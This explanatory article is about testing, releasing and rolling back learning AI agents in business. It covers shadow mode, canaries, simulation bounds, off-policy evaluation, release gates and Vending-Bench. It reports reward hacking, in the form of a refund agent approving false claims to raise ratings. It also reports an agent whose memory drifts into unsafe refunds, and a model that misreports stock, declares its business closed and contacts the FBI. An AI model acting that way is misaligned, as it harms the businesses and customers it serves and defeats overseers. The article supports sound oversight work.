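# Moving learning AI agents from simulation into live business operations: testing, oversight and rollback

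## Learning agents and the stages between simulation and live use

Many businesses use software agents to set prices, match drivers with riders, run cooling plants, answer customers and write code. Most of these agents change only when their makers release a new version. Some keep learning from the results of their own decisions while they work, which makes them harder to test, because an agent that a company examines thoroughly in spring may behave differently by summer. Engineers introduce new agents in stages, starting with old records and simulators, then silent trials, then a small share of real work. They also keep ways to stop an agent or return to an earlier version.

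### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes a situation, picks an action, and then receives a number called the reward and a new situation. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in a given situation, and training aims to increase the reward.

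Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day, and its agent can approve a request, refuse it, ask the customer for more information or pass the case to a member of staff. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) contains a set of rules that would suit such a shop. Under these rules, the agent should approve a refund of 60 dollars against a refundable balance of 80 if the checks on ownership, permission, currency and disputes all pass. It should ask for more information if the permission is unknown, and refuse if the permission is plainly missing. If a dispute has frozen the order, it should pass the case to a member of staff. Retailers also call such written rules a policy, but the agent's policy is whatever it actually does. The rules don't establish whether an item arrived broken, so the agent has to learn to judge that.

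Suppose the shop sets the reward as the customer's rating the next day, from 1 to 5, minus one point for every 30 dollars paid out, and that customers give a 5 when they are paid and a 1 when they are not. Approving a 60-dollar claim then earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, and refusing it earns 1. At 120 dollars, the two choices earn the same. For smaller claims, the agent earns the most by approving every one, including false ones. Raising the reward in ways the designers did not want is called reward hacking, and here a simple comparison of scores is enough to produce it.

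Counting future rewards would not help. Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize the return, which Bista defines as the sum of all later rewards, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A customer who discovers that false claims pay will file more of them, and each one earns the agent another 3 points, which increases its return.

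### Three ways to change after launch

The most direct way for an agent to learn from live use is to adjust its model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. According to Cursor's *real time rl for composer*, each cycle of about five hours collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and releases an updated version to users.

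An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that behaviour depends on prompts, memory, tools and workflows as well as on the model. A system can rewrite any of these from experience. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that drafts strategies for a recommendation service, collects the results of live tests, and stores them to consult when it drafts the next strategy. The refund agent might similarly keep a note that customers who mention a birthday give high ratings after a refund. It would then be more likely to approve the next claim that mentions a birthday, even though nobody had retrained it.

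Agents can also learn through scheduled retraining. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026; SDLC stands for software development life cycle) describes pipelines that fetch fresh data, train a candidate model and evaluate it. They run at set times or when monitors detect drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The shop might retrain every Sunday night on the week's 14,000 cases.

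Researchers define learning in agents differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents that modify themselves based on their own experience, with a lasting effect on their policy and some capacity to start the learning themselves. This definition excludes agents that only follow an instruction for the length of one conversation, and traditional pipelines in which engineers select the data and schedule the updates. The second exclusion is less important for testing, because a model that retrains every Sunday on the outcomes of its own refunds still changes with experience. It therefore counts as a learning agent in the broad sense, even if engineers set the schedule.

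A frozen agent, by contrast, keeps its weights, instructions and memory fixed between releases. Engineers may replace it often, and may train the replacement on last month's cases, but people build and test each new release and decide whether to deploy it. An agent that is automatically retrained every Sunday is also fixed during the week, but it counts as a learning agent because its own results automatically produce its successor. A program that automatically approves every refund under 20 dollars is not a learning agent, even if it decides millions of cases, because it doesn't learn from the results.

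Frozen agents can also start to fail over time. Alenezi notes that a system that met its requirements on one date may fail them later, even if nobody has changed it, because conditions have changed. For example, if the shop starts selling furniture, an agent trained to handle only books may have to deal with a complaint about a broken wardrobe.

### From old records to full use

Published sequences of stages differ in detail. Bista's sequence starts with held-out test scenarios, followed by stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a simulator fitted to one installation), shadow mode, a canary release and full use. Alenezi also lists A/B tests. A release gate is a stated condition that the new version must meet to move from one stage to the next. If the new version fails in live use, a rollback returns the system to an earlier version, or an older or simpler fallback controller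 takes over.

In the shop, an older program with fixed rules decides refunds today, and the new agent is to replace it.

| Stage | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Old requests, the old program's decisions and their outcomes | Any consequence of the new agent's choices | No customer, as long as the records stay private |
| Simulator | The agent and its software | Customers, payments and the passing of time | No customer |
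| Shadow mode | Today's requests and data feeds | The agent's actions, which nobody carries out | No customer through a decision, though live personal data pass through a new system |
| Canary release | Everything, for about 200 requests a day | Full volume and, under a cap, large sums | Those customers, and the shop's accounts |
| A/B test | Everything, for 1,000 requests a day | A shop in which only the new version operates | Half the customers |
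| Full use | Everything | A comparison with the old program | All the customers, and the shop |

Replay lets the shop run a year of old requests, 730,000 of them, through the agent before it deals with customers. This catches an agent that approves 90 dollars against a refundable balance of 80, or overlooks a dispute freeze, because the record holds everything needed to detect the mistake. Replay cannot show the result of a decision that the old program never made. If that program refused every claim without a photograph, the records contain nobody who got a refund without one, so the shop cannot check whether such customers were honest. Off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, has little data for these cases either. Records also become outdated. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*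 (2026) points out that no recorded trace fully matches live traffic, and that a version that coped with yesterday's workload may not cope with today's.

A simulator includes customers who react to the agent's decisions. Over a simulated month, they find out that claims under 120 dollars always succeed and file more of them. Payouts rise, which reveals the flaw in the reward before it costs the business any money. This works only if the builders made the simulated customers able to lie. The simulator also won't show a successful excuse spreading through a web forum unless it includes forums.

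*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) shows how much such details matter. In its simulated online florist, customers who wait for a better offer are recorded as lost sales, so the agent underestimates demand once waiting becomes common. A simulator in which everyone either buys at once or leaves for good would have hidden this problem. The difference between an agent's performance in a simulator and in live use is called the simulation gap, and Cursor cites the error that simulated users introduce as a reason for training on real ones. Training on real users closes the gap, but it also exposes them to the latest version's mistakes.

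A dry run records what the agent would do without doing it. Shadow mode is a dry run on live requests, alongside the system that makes the real decisions. Suppose the payments database takes ten minutes to update a customer's balance, and a customer asks for the same refund twice in five minutes. The agent approves both. A shadow run would expose this error, but replay would not, because the old records show the corrected balance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared the two kinds of testing, isolated sandbox tests and shadow runs, in an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, which control a robot or another physical body. Sandbox tests found 60% of the detected faults and shadow runs found the other 40%. Unstable retrying after a failure appeared only in shadow mode, under live timing. The percentages depend on which faults the experiment contained and may not hold for a refund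 desk, but refund desks also have to deal with late data and slow connections.

Customers are never told what a shadow agent decided, so the shop cannot learn how they would have reacted. The agent also never sends a payment, so shadow testing could miss a fault in which the payment service times out, the agent tries again, and the customer receives 60 dollars twice.

A canary release catches that problem because it gives the new version a small, limited share of real work. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests ten per cent of live traffic as an example, and warns that a fix can do well on a curated test set and still do worse on the unusual documents that real users send. For the shop, ten per cent means 200 requests a day, perhaps with a cap of 100 dollars on each refund. With that cap, the canary won't test how the new version handles a 400-dollar claim, and a fault that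 affects one request in 5,000 will probably not appear among the week's 1,400 requests. Timing also matters, because a canary in the first week of January handles mostly unwanted presents. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) adds that when engineers retrain a model in response to drift, the data shift during the comparison, and the disturbance that prompted the retraining may also have corrupted the new version.

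It is debatable whether an agent that moves money should go into a live canary at all. Lonkar thinks splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but that shadow mode, or a mode in which a person approves each action, may be more suitable for one that changes records or triggers outside actions. An agent that issues refunds belongs to the second group. A clerk who confirms every payment would stop most double refunds, but would have to make 200 confirmations a day.

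Engineers use a canary mainly to find failures, and an A/B test to find out whether the new version is better. In the A/B test, the shop randomly assigns half its customers to the old program and half to the agent, and follows both groups for a month. Bista calls shadow mode passive and A/B testing active, since the new policy's decisions now affect real users, and advises using shadow mode first where safety is at stake. Suppose the agent words its refusals curtly. Refused customers give a 1 whichever system refused them, so the reward looks the same. But those who got the curt refusals buy less over the following weeks, and comparing the two groups shows this.

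A split test can miss effects that spread from one group of customers to the other. When word gets round that the shop pays any claim under 120 dollars, customers in both groups start submitting doubtful claims. Claims rise equally in both groups, so comparing them does not show that the agent caused the increase. A switchback test, in which the whole shop alternates between the two versions, for example daily, avoids serving neighbours under different rules at the same time. It would not help much here, because a rumour lasts longer than a day.

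In full use, the agent decides all 2,000 requests, and situations appear that no test contained. For instance, a fraud ring that tries different wordings until one works will show up as a surge of near-identical claims. But the old program has stopped, so its decisions can no longer be compared with the agent's. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, she may leave without complaining, and no figure on the manager's screen changes. She also sends no more requests, so she drops out of the data for the next round of training. The agent's actions therefore shape the data it later learns from, and Alenezi warns that systems with such feedback loops can amplify their own biases.

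### When the version under test keeps changing

The stages are based on the assumption that the agent leaving one stage is the same agent that enters the next. This is true of a frozen agent, but a learning agent changes as it works. Gao and colleagues describe this change with an update rule, Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ), in which the next version of the agent depends on the current version (Π), what it just did (τ) and the feedback it received (r). Tests before launch examine Π₀, but customers deal with Π₁, Π₂ and later versions. How those versions behave depends on f and on the customers themselves.

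At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a one-week canary in the shop would span about 33 versions, each deciding about 42 requests. The week's average would not show how any single version performed, least of all the one that then takes over the other 1,800 requests a day. A shop with 2,000 requests a day produces far less data to learn from than a code editor and would presumably update less often, but even with nightly updates, each version would decide only 200 canary requests.

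Lonkar concludes that a candidate should not change itself during a canary, because engineers would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the audit. If it must adapt, each resulting version counts as a new candidate or needs a separately justified procedure for learning in service. This is a proposal, and Lonkar has tried the framework only on synthetic data, not on a working agent. The reasoning is hard to fault, but the rule stops the agent from learning during the test, which defeats part of the purpose of using a learning agent.

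Freezing the weights would not be enough, because an agent's behaviour can also change through its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases in memory. They ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. In a separate test with hand-written memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer once the researchers removed the memories. Ten queries give only a rough measure of safety, and simulated customers may behave differently from real ones. Still, at 2,000 requests a day, the shop's agent would handle sixty cases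 in about 43 minutes, so a similar change could occur between a manager's morning check and the next one at midday.

A less obvious problem with shadow mode is that it records outcomes only for the old program's decisions. An agent that learns during the shadow run therefore learns from refunds it did not grant. The run can't test the feedback loop that most needs testing, in which the agent's own generosity with refunds affects the ratings it learns from.

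Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If the shop lets every nightly version wrongly approve 0.1 percentage points more requests than the last, each step looks harmless, but after thirty nights the agent could be making 60 more wrongful refunds a day than at the start. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and requires a fresh test before anyone replaces the reference. By the time this comparison detects the decline, a rollback can restore the old weights but not the money already refunded. The shop also needs compensating actions, which are new steps, such as a corrected invoice, that offset what it cannot undo, and customers who have already spent the refund will be unhappy about them.

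Scheduled retraining is the easiest of the three kinds of change to fit into the stages, because it produces distinct versions at known times. A version trained on Sunday can go through replay that night and run in shadow mode on Monday, but a four-week A/B test would still be running when the next version is ready the following Sunday. The shop therefore has to retrain less often or put most versions into live use without a full A/B test.

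## What calculation shows about tests before release

A shop that retrains its refund agent every Sunday has about a week to test each version, and arithmetic can show how much a week of testing can establish. A mathematical result applies to any system that meets its assumptions, whether a refund agent or a cooling plant, but it takes evidence to show that a particular business meets them. Several of the results are worst-case bounds, and real systems often do better.

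### Small errors in a simulator

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of a policy's performance when the simulator is only slightly wrong about each step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002.

The lemma compares a real task with a simulated one. Both have the same possible situations, the same actions and the same discount factor γ, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The simulator's expected reward may be wrong by at most εᵣ in any situation. Its probabilities for what happens next may also be wrong. To measure that error, take the real and the simulated probability of each possible next situation and add up the absolute differences. This sum, the L1 error, must not exceed εₚ in any situation, whatever the agent does. The value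 of a policy, meaning its expected return, then differs between the simulator and reality by at most

εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₚ/(2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose the simulated rewards are exactly right, γ is 0.99 and εₚ is 0.01. A simulator has this small L1 error if it predicts that 2% of customers leave after a decision when the true figure is 2.5%, because the probabilities of leaving and staying are each off by 0.005. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step. The second term of the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. A simulator that is wrong by half a percentage point per step could therefore misjudge a policy's value by about half the largest possible value.

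The loss is large because the task is long. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter, and an early mistake about who stays affects every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the loss from wrong probabilities grows with the square of this effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that errors in the rewards do less harm. With a γ of 0.9, only about ten steps matter, and the same L1 error limits the loss to at most 4.5% of the largest possible value.

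These figures are worst cases, and the original formula overstates even the worst case. According to Lobel and Parr, the usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead tracked the share of probability on which simulator and reality still agree. At least 1 − εₚ/2 of that share remains after each step. Their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − εₚ/2)), which gives about 33 in the worked case instead of 49.5.

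Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches that figure, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. In the shop example, the simulated customer stays forever and earns the shop a reward of 1 at every step, while the real customer has a 0.5% chance of leaving for good at each step. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is about 67. Errors do this much damage only when they all point the same way. A simulator that loses some customers too early and others too late will be closer to the truth.

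Training, however, tends to favour errors that point the same way. The lemma covers any single policy, but an agent trained in a simulator ends up with the policy that scores highest there. That policy may score highest because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Suppose the shop compares 100 refund policies, each worth 50, and the simulator's estimates scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner will score about 62.5 on average, 12.5 points above its true value. With 10,000 policies, the winner will score about 69. The average error grows with the number of policies compared, and a learning agent searches far more policies than a person could list.

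Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from choosing the wrong policy in the simulator can be up to twice the bound for a single policy, because the simulator can underrate the best policy and overrate the one selected. In the worked case, that limit is about 66 out of 100.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a second version of the lemma that is more useful in practice. Its bound depends on the error of the fitted simulator and the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. A business can check the simulator against records it held back from fitting, and it can compare the two policies directly. The distance between policies is a reason to change a policy in small steps, since a simulator fitted to data from a cautious refund policy gives little information about a generous one.

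### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation can work without a simulator. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives some old records more weight than others so that together they resemble what the new policy would have produced.

Suppose the old policy approved each doubtful claim with a 10% probability, and the new one would approve them all. Out of 1,000 records of doubtful claims, about 100 are approvals. Each approval represents ten claims, so it gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each refusal gets a weight of 0. If the approved claims earned an average reward of 3, the estimated average reward for the new policy is 100 × 10 × 3/1,000 = 3.

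The same reasoning works for a record with several decisions. The probability of a whole record is a product of two kinds of factors: how likely the customer was to react in each way, and how likely the policy was to choose each action. The customer's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. If μ is the old policy, π the new one, and s and a are the situation and action at each step, the remaining ratio is

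w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)/μ(aₙ|sₙ).

Multiplying a record's probability under the old policy by w gives its probability under the new one. The average of w times the return over the old records is therefore an estimate of the new policy's average return that is correct on average, and the shop can calculate it without a theory of how customers behave.

Estimating a new policy's results from an old policy's records requires suitable records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the conditions. One customer's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as it could if customers spread rumours about easy refunds. The records must include everything that influenced both the old decision and its outcome. If a clerk approved some claims because the caller sounded honest, and nobody wrote that down, the records will make approval look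 better than it would be for claims in general. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one would take.

The shop fails the last condition because its old program follows fixed rules. Wherever the new agent would decide differently, μ is zero and the weight is undefined. The shop could fix this by having the old program choose at random for a few months in a small share of cases where a mistake would cost little, and storing the probabilities. A learning agent's probabilities change with every version, so each record needs the ones that applied at the time. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* that if an agent bases its actions on earlier results, the plain average of an action's outcomes can be biased, and that dividing by the stored probabilities removes the bias.

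Even with perfect records, the method fails on long tasks. If the new policy always takes actions that the old one took 10% of the time, one record in ten matches it for a single step. Over five steps, only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) matches, and it gets a weight of 100,000. Suppose the shop's 730,000 requests a year formed 146,000 customer histories of five decisions each. On average, 1.46 of them would match. There is nearly a one in four chance that none would match, making the estimate zero. With one match, the estimate would be about 0.7 times that customer's return. With two matches that had similar returns, it would be about 1.4 times that return.

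Rawat gives a small example in which a policy decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. The old policy chose by coin toss, and the new one follows a fixed rule. Of twelve records, each four periods long, only one matches the new rule throughout. That record gets a weight of 16 and the other eleven get 0, so the estimate depends entirely on one engine. The estimate is 2.97, but the true value is 2.05.

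The weights vary much more in longer tasks. In a simulated programme of home visits to families, Rawat calculated that the variance of the weights was 2.8 over 4 steps, 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64. An estimate of the same variance from 100,000 simulated records was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance cannot be. Records with enormous weights are so rare that the sample contained none. A company in this position would see an estimate that looked stable and have no warning that it was worthless.

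Other estimators do much better. Rawat tested several on the home-visit programme, where the true answer is known, using 500 records of 64 steps each.

| Method | How it works | Typical error, relative to the true value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Multiplies each record's return by w | 285% | Long tasks |
| Per-decision weighting | Weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point | 206% | Long tasks |
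| Doubly robust | Predicts rewards with a fitted model and corrects the predictions with weights | 124% | Long tasks, or wrong probabilities for the old policy |
| Marginalised weighting | Weights each situation by how often each policy reaches it | 13% | Tasks in which the current situation leaves out relevant history |
| Direct method | Fits a model to the records and uses no weights | 3% | A model of the wrong form |

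Conditions favoured the direct method, because the programme had only five possible situations and the fitted model had the right form. When Rawat deliberately gave the method a wrong model in a 16-step version, its average error rose from 0.001 to 0.38, and more records would not have removed that error. The direct method is in effect a simulator built from records, so the simulation lemma applies to it too. An organisation therefore has to choose between the direct method, which needs a good model, and one that needs an unrealistic number of records.

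Real data can leave the question open even under good conditions. Rawat describes an evaluation by Liao and colleagues (2021) of a phone app that suggested short walks. The app had decided at random whether to send a suggestion, five times a day for 42 days, and the analysis covered 37 people. Sending suggestions only at home or at work appeared to add about 55 steps in the following half hour, compared with sending none. The 95% confidence interval just included zero, so the data did not establish that the suggestions helped.

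### A guarantee of "no worse than before"

A manager may need to know only that a new policy is very unlikely to be worse than the present one, rather than its exact value. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure that provides this assurance. The user sets a minimum performance, such as the estimated performance of the present policy, and a tolerated risk δ, such as 5%. The procedure then either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

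The procedure uses a fifth of the records to search for a promising candidate and keeps the rest for a single test of that candidate. This split prevents the common mistake of testing many candidates on the same records. If the shop tested two poor policies that way, each with a 5% risk of passing, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 10%, and a real search tries thousands. The test calculates a lower limit for the candidate's performance from importance-weighted returns. In its strictest form, the test caps very large weighted returns, which can only lower the average, and then subtracts a safety margin that shrinks as records accumulate.

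On Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict test first approved an improvement with 900 records. A search that stayed closer to the original policy reduced this to 400. A looser statistical method needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. For a task of choosing advertisements for website visitors, based on data from a large company, the researchers extended their plots to 3,000 records to cover what the strict test required. In these simulations, the procedure wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of trials on Mountain Car and in none on the other tasks. The allowed rate was 5%, so the guarantee was conservative in these tests.

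The refund shop would produce 3,000 records in less than two days. But the test relies on importance weights, so it needs short tasks and an old policy that made some random choices. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) criticises importance weighting for its high variance and its failure on long tasks. It proposes an alternative with Bayesian guarantees, which needs a model of the task.

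A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only the reward. Given enough suitable records, the refund agent that approves every claim under 120 dollars would pass a test of "no worse than before" without any statistical error.

### Responses to actions that nobody took

Parikh and colleagues, most of whom work on Amazon's supply chain, give the example of a store that orders its usual quantity and sells out. The retailer cannot tell whether a larger order would also have sold out, and a longer record of sold-out days does not help it find out.

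Shadow mode has the same gap wherever the new agent disagrees with the old system. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles a week at 40 dollars each, and each kettle costs it 20 dollars. The shadow agent proposes a price of 36. If the shop's rival does nothing and sales rise to 140, weekly profit goes from 2,000 dollars to 2,240. If the rival matches the new price at once and sales stay at 100, profit falls to 1,600. In shadow mode, neither customers nor the rival see the price of 36, so in both cases the log shows a price of 40, a proposal of 36 and 100 sales. Even a year of shadow testing would not show the shop how its rival would respond.

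Parikh and colleagues prove that if two possible worlds differ only in the results of an untried action, no analysis of the records can tell them apart until somebody tries it. A detector's chance of raising a justified alarm can exceed its chance of raising a false one by at most the probability that the business tries the action at least once. If that probability is 10%, the difference is at most ten percentage points. This limit applies to every such case, whereas the simulation lemma gives a worst-case bound that typical cases might beat.

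Regularly refitting the simulator to fresh records does not solve the problem, since a simulator that learns about each action separately keeps its old estimate for actions that nobody takes. Parikh and colleagues constructed a case that shows how expensive this can become. One action pays a constant amount, while another starts out paying less but improves with each period the business spends on the first. Suppose the second action starts 10 dollars a day behind and gains 1 dollar a day. Over 100 days, the best plan is to switch after day 55 and earn an extra 45 dollars a day for the remaining 45 days, or 2,025 dollars in total. Over 200 days, the best plan earns an extra 9,025 dollars. A business that never tries the second action misses these gains however often it retrains.

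Records can provide evidence about an untried action if a reliable theory links it to actions already taken. If demand for kettles and toasters always rises and falls together, toaster sales may show that a larger order of kettles would sell. Without such a theory, somebody has to try the action, preferably in a few places and for a limited time.

Parikh and colleagues compared the options in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy improved on the original ordering policy by more than about 3%. When unsold stock was expensive and demand rose across the whole fleet without showing in ordinary records, refitting the simulator raised the total reward by a median of 51%, and adding small randomised trials raised it by 72%. Where nothing had changed, the trials reduced the reward by about 2%, while two methods that experimented on all machines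 without a spending limit reduced it by between 16% and 96%. The simulation used no real sales data, and the advantage of the trials nearly disappeared in a small fleet where demand kept shifting back. Choosing trials at random worked about as well as choosing them with the simulator, which was mainly useful for deciding whether to run a trial and estimating its cost. Companies can also run live trials without a simulator.

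### What an error-free dry run proves

Staff can spot some mistakes, such as approving a $90 refund when only $80 is refundable, without seeing how the customer reacts. Suppose they check 1,000 of the agent's shadow decisions and find no such mistakes. The agent may never make them, or the sample may have missed them by chance.

If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it handles 1,000 test cases without an error is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, assuming that the cases are independent. For p = 0.3%, this chance is about 5%. An error-free test of 1,000 cases therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with a 0.3% error rate that made 2,000 decisions a day would average six errors a day. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n error-free cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

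The rule gives an upper limit on the error rate, and the real rate may be much lower. To lower the limit to one error a day, the shop needs 6,000 clean cases, which takes three days of shadow running with every decision checked. To lower it to one error a month, the shop needs 180,000 clean cases, which takes ninety days. A single error among the first 1,000 cases raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%, or more than nine errors a day.

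All of this assumes that live cases resemble the tested ones. Thomas and colleagues make the same assumption for their guarantee, which is only approximate if the environment changes. They mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. A thousand clean cases from January are weak evidence about how the agent will perform in May. The shop also learns little more from near-identical claims by a single fraud ring than it would from one of them.

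The shop can learn more from the same effort by testing risky cases separately. If only 20 of the 1,000 clean cases involved more than 300 dollars, the upper limit for large claims is about 14%, far above the limit for all cases together. Checking several hundred old large claims would lower that limit much more than checking another thousand ordinary requests.

### A fixed test and a stream of new versions

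The rule of three also applies to a release gate. If the shop releases a version only after it handles 1,000 test cases without an error, a version with an error rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing. The shop might accept this risk for a frozen agent that changes once a year. But a learning agent keeps producing new versions, and each harmful one is another chance for the gate to miss a problem.

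The gate stops a harmful version with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, it stops 20 harmful versions in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If one update in ten is harmful, an agent updated nightly will produce 20 harmful versions in about 200 days.

The chance of passing at least one bad version depends on whether the test results are independent. If all 20 versions share one flaw and face the same 1,000 cases, they may all pass or all fail together. The chance that at least one passes is then still 5%, but if one passes, they all do. At the other extreme, the risks add up. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. The limit is kδ, or 100% if that is smaller, rather than 2δ, where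 δ is the risk per round. With a 5% risk per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so provides no guarantee. Thomas notes that this worst-case limit may be too high, and leaves open whether the lower figure for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, applies when the rounds share training data.

Reusing test cases creates another problem, because each result influences which version the engineers or the training program try next, and later versions gradually adapt to the test. Thomas and colleagues describe this as choosing a hypothesis and testing it on the same data. They still recommended reusing old test records in their own procedure, because they expected the benefit of a larger test set to far outweigh the small bias. That may be right for a few updates but is harder to defend for hundreds.

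The straightforward remedy is to test every version on fresh cases and set a stricter limit. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 updates, the shop can allow each harmful version only a 0.25% chance of passing. This takes about 2,000 clean cases instead of 1,000, because the number of cases grows only logarithmically as the limit tightens. A year of nightly updates would take almost 3,000 cases per version, but the shop receives only 2,000 requests a day, so it could update every second night at most. Some proposed release protocols for self-updating agents use statistics of this kind.

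A stricter gate also blocks more good versions. A version that makes one error a day, an error rate of 0.05%, fails the original test of 1,000 clean cases 39% of the time and would fail a test of 3,000 clean cases 78% of the time. A rule that tolerates a few errors in a much larger sample better separates good versions from bad ones, but the sample takes longer to collect, and the agent must stay frozen in the meantime.

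## Laboratory and simulated-business experiments

Worst-case bounds don't show how inaccurate a particular simulator is. Measuring that requires running an agent in the simulator and then in a real business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has come close to doing this with small shops. It scores agents on a simulated vending machine, and since 2025 it has also put agents in charge of real vending machines, a store and a café. These agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write messages and operate software tools. In the shop trial that Anthropic has described in most detail, nobody trained the model on the shop's results, so the trial gives evidence about the gap between simulation and real business but very little about learning through updates to the model's weights.

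### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, which costs 2 dollars a day. The agent can search the web for products, read and send emails, and check its storage and bank balance. It can't operate the machine directly, so it instructs a second program to stock the slots, set the prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. In most runs the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and has to keep anything older in a notepad or database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

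When the agent emails a real wholesaler, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the wholesaler's reply using facts about the company from the web. The simulation of customers is much simpler. GPT-4o supplies three numbers for each product, which the simulator reuses throughout: a reference price, the usual daily sales, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Suppose these are 2 dollars, ten cans and −1.5 for a brand of cola. If the agent charges 2.20 dollars, 10% more, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 cans and daily revenue drops from 20 dollars to 18.70. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

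Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did the agent's job for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
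| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average result, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four for OpenAI's o3-mini. In Sonnet's best run, the agent tracked each product's daily sales and identified higher sales at weekends. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated its stock as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to fill the machine, and declared the business closed. When the simulator kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point when the model's memory filled up.

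Five runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a model breaks down. Two failures in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true failure rate. A manager who looked only at the averages would choose Sonnet without knowing how often it would fail.

### The second version and its competitors

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs its machine for a full simulated year, and the headline score is still an average of five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists the additions, including suppliers who quote unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they offered, and customers who want refunds. The score is now the final bank balance. Futurism reports that Andon Labs based these changes on experience with its real machines, so the simulator included these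 problems only after they had occurred in live operation.

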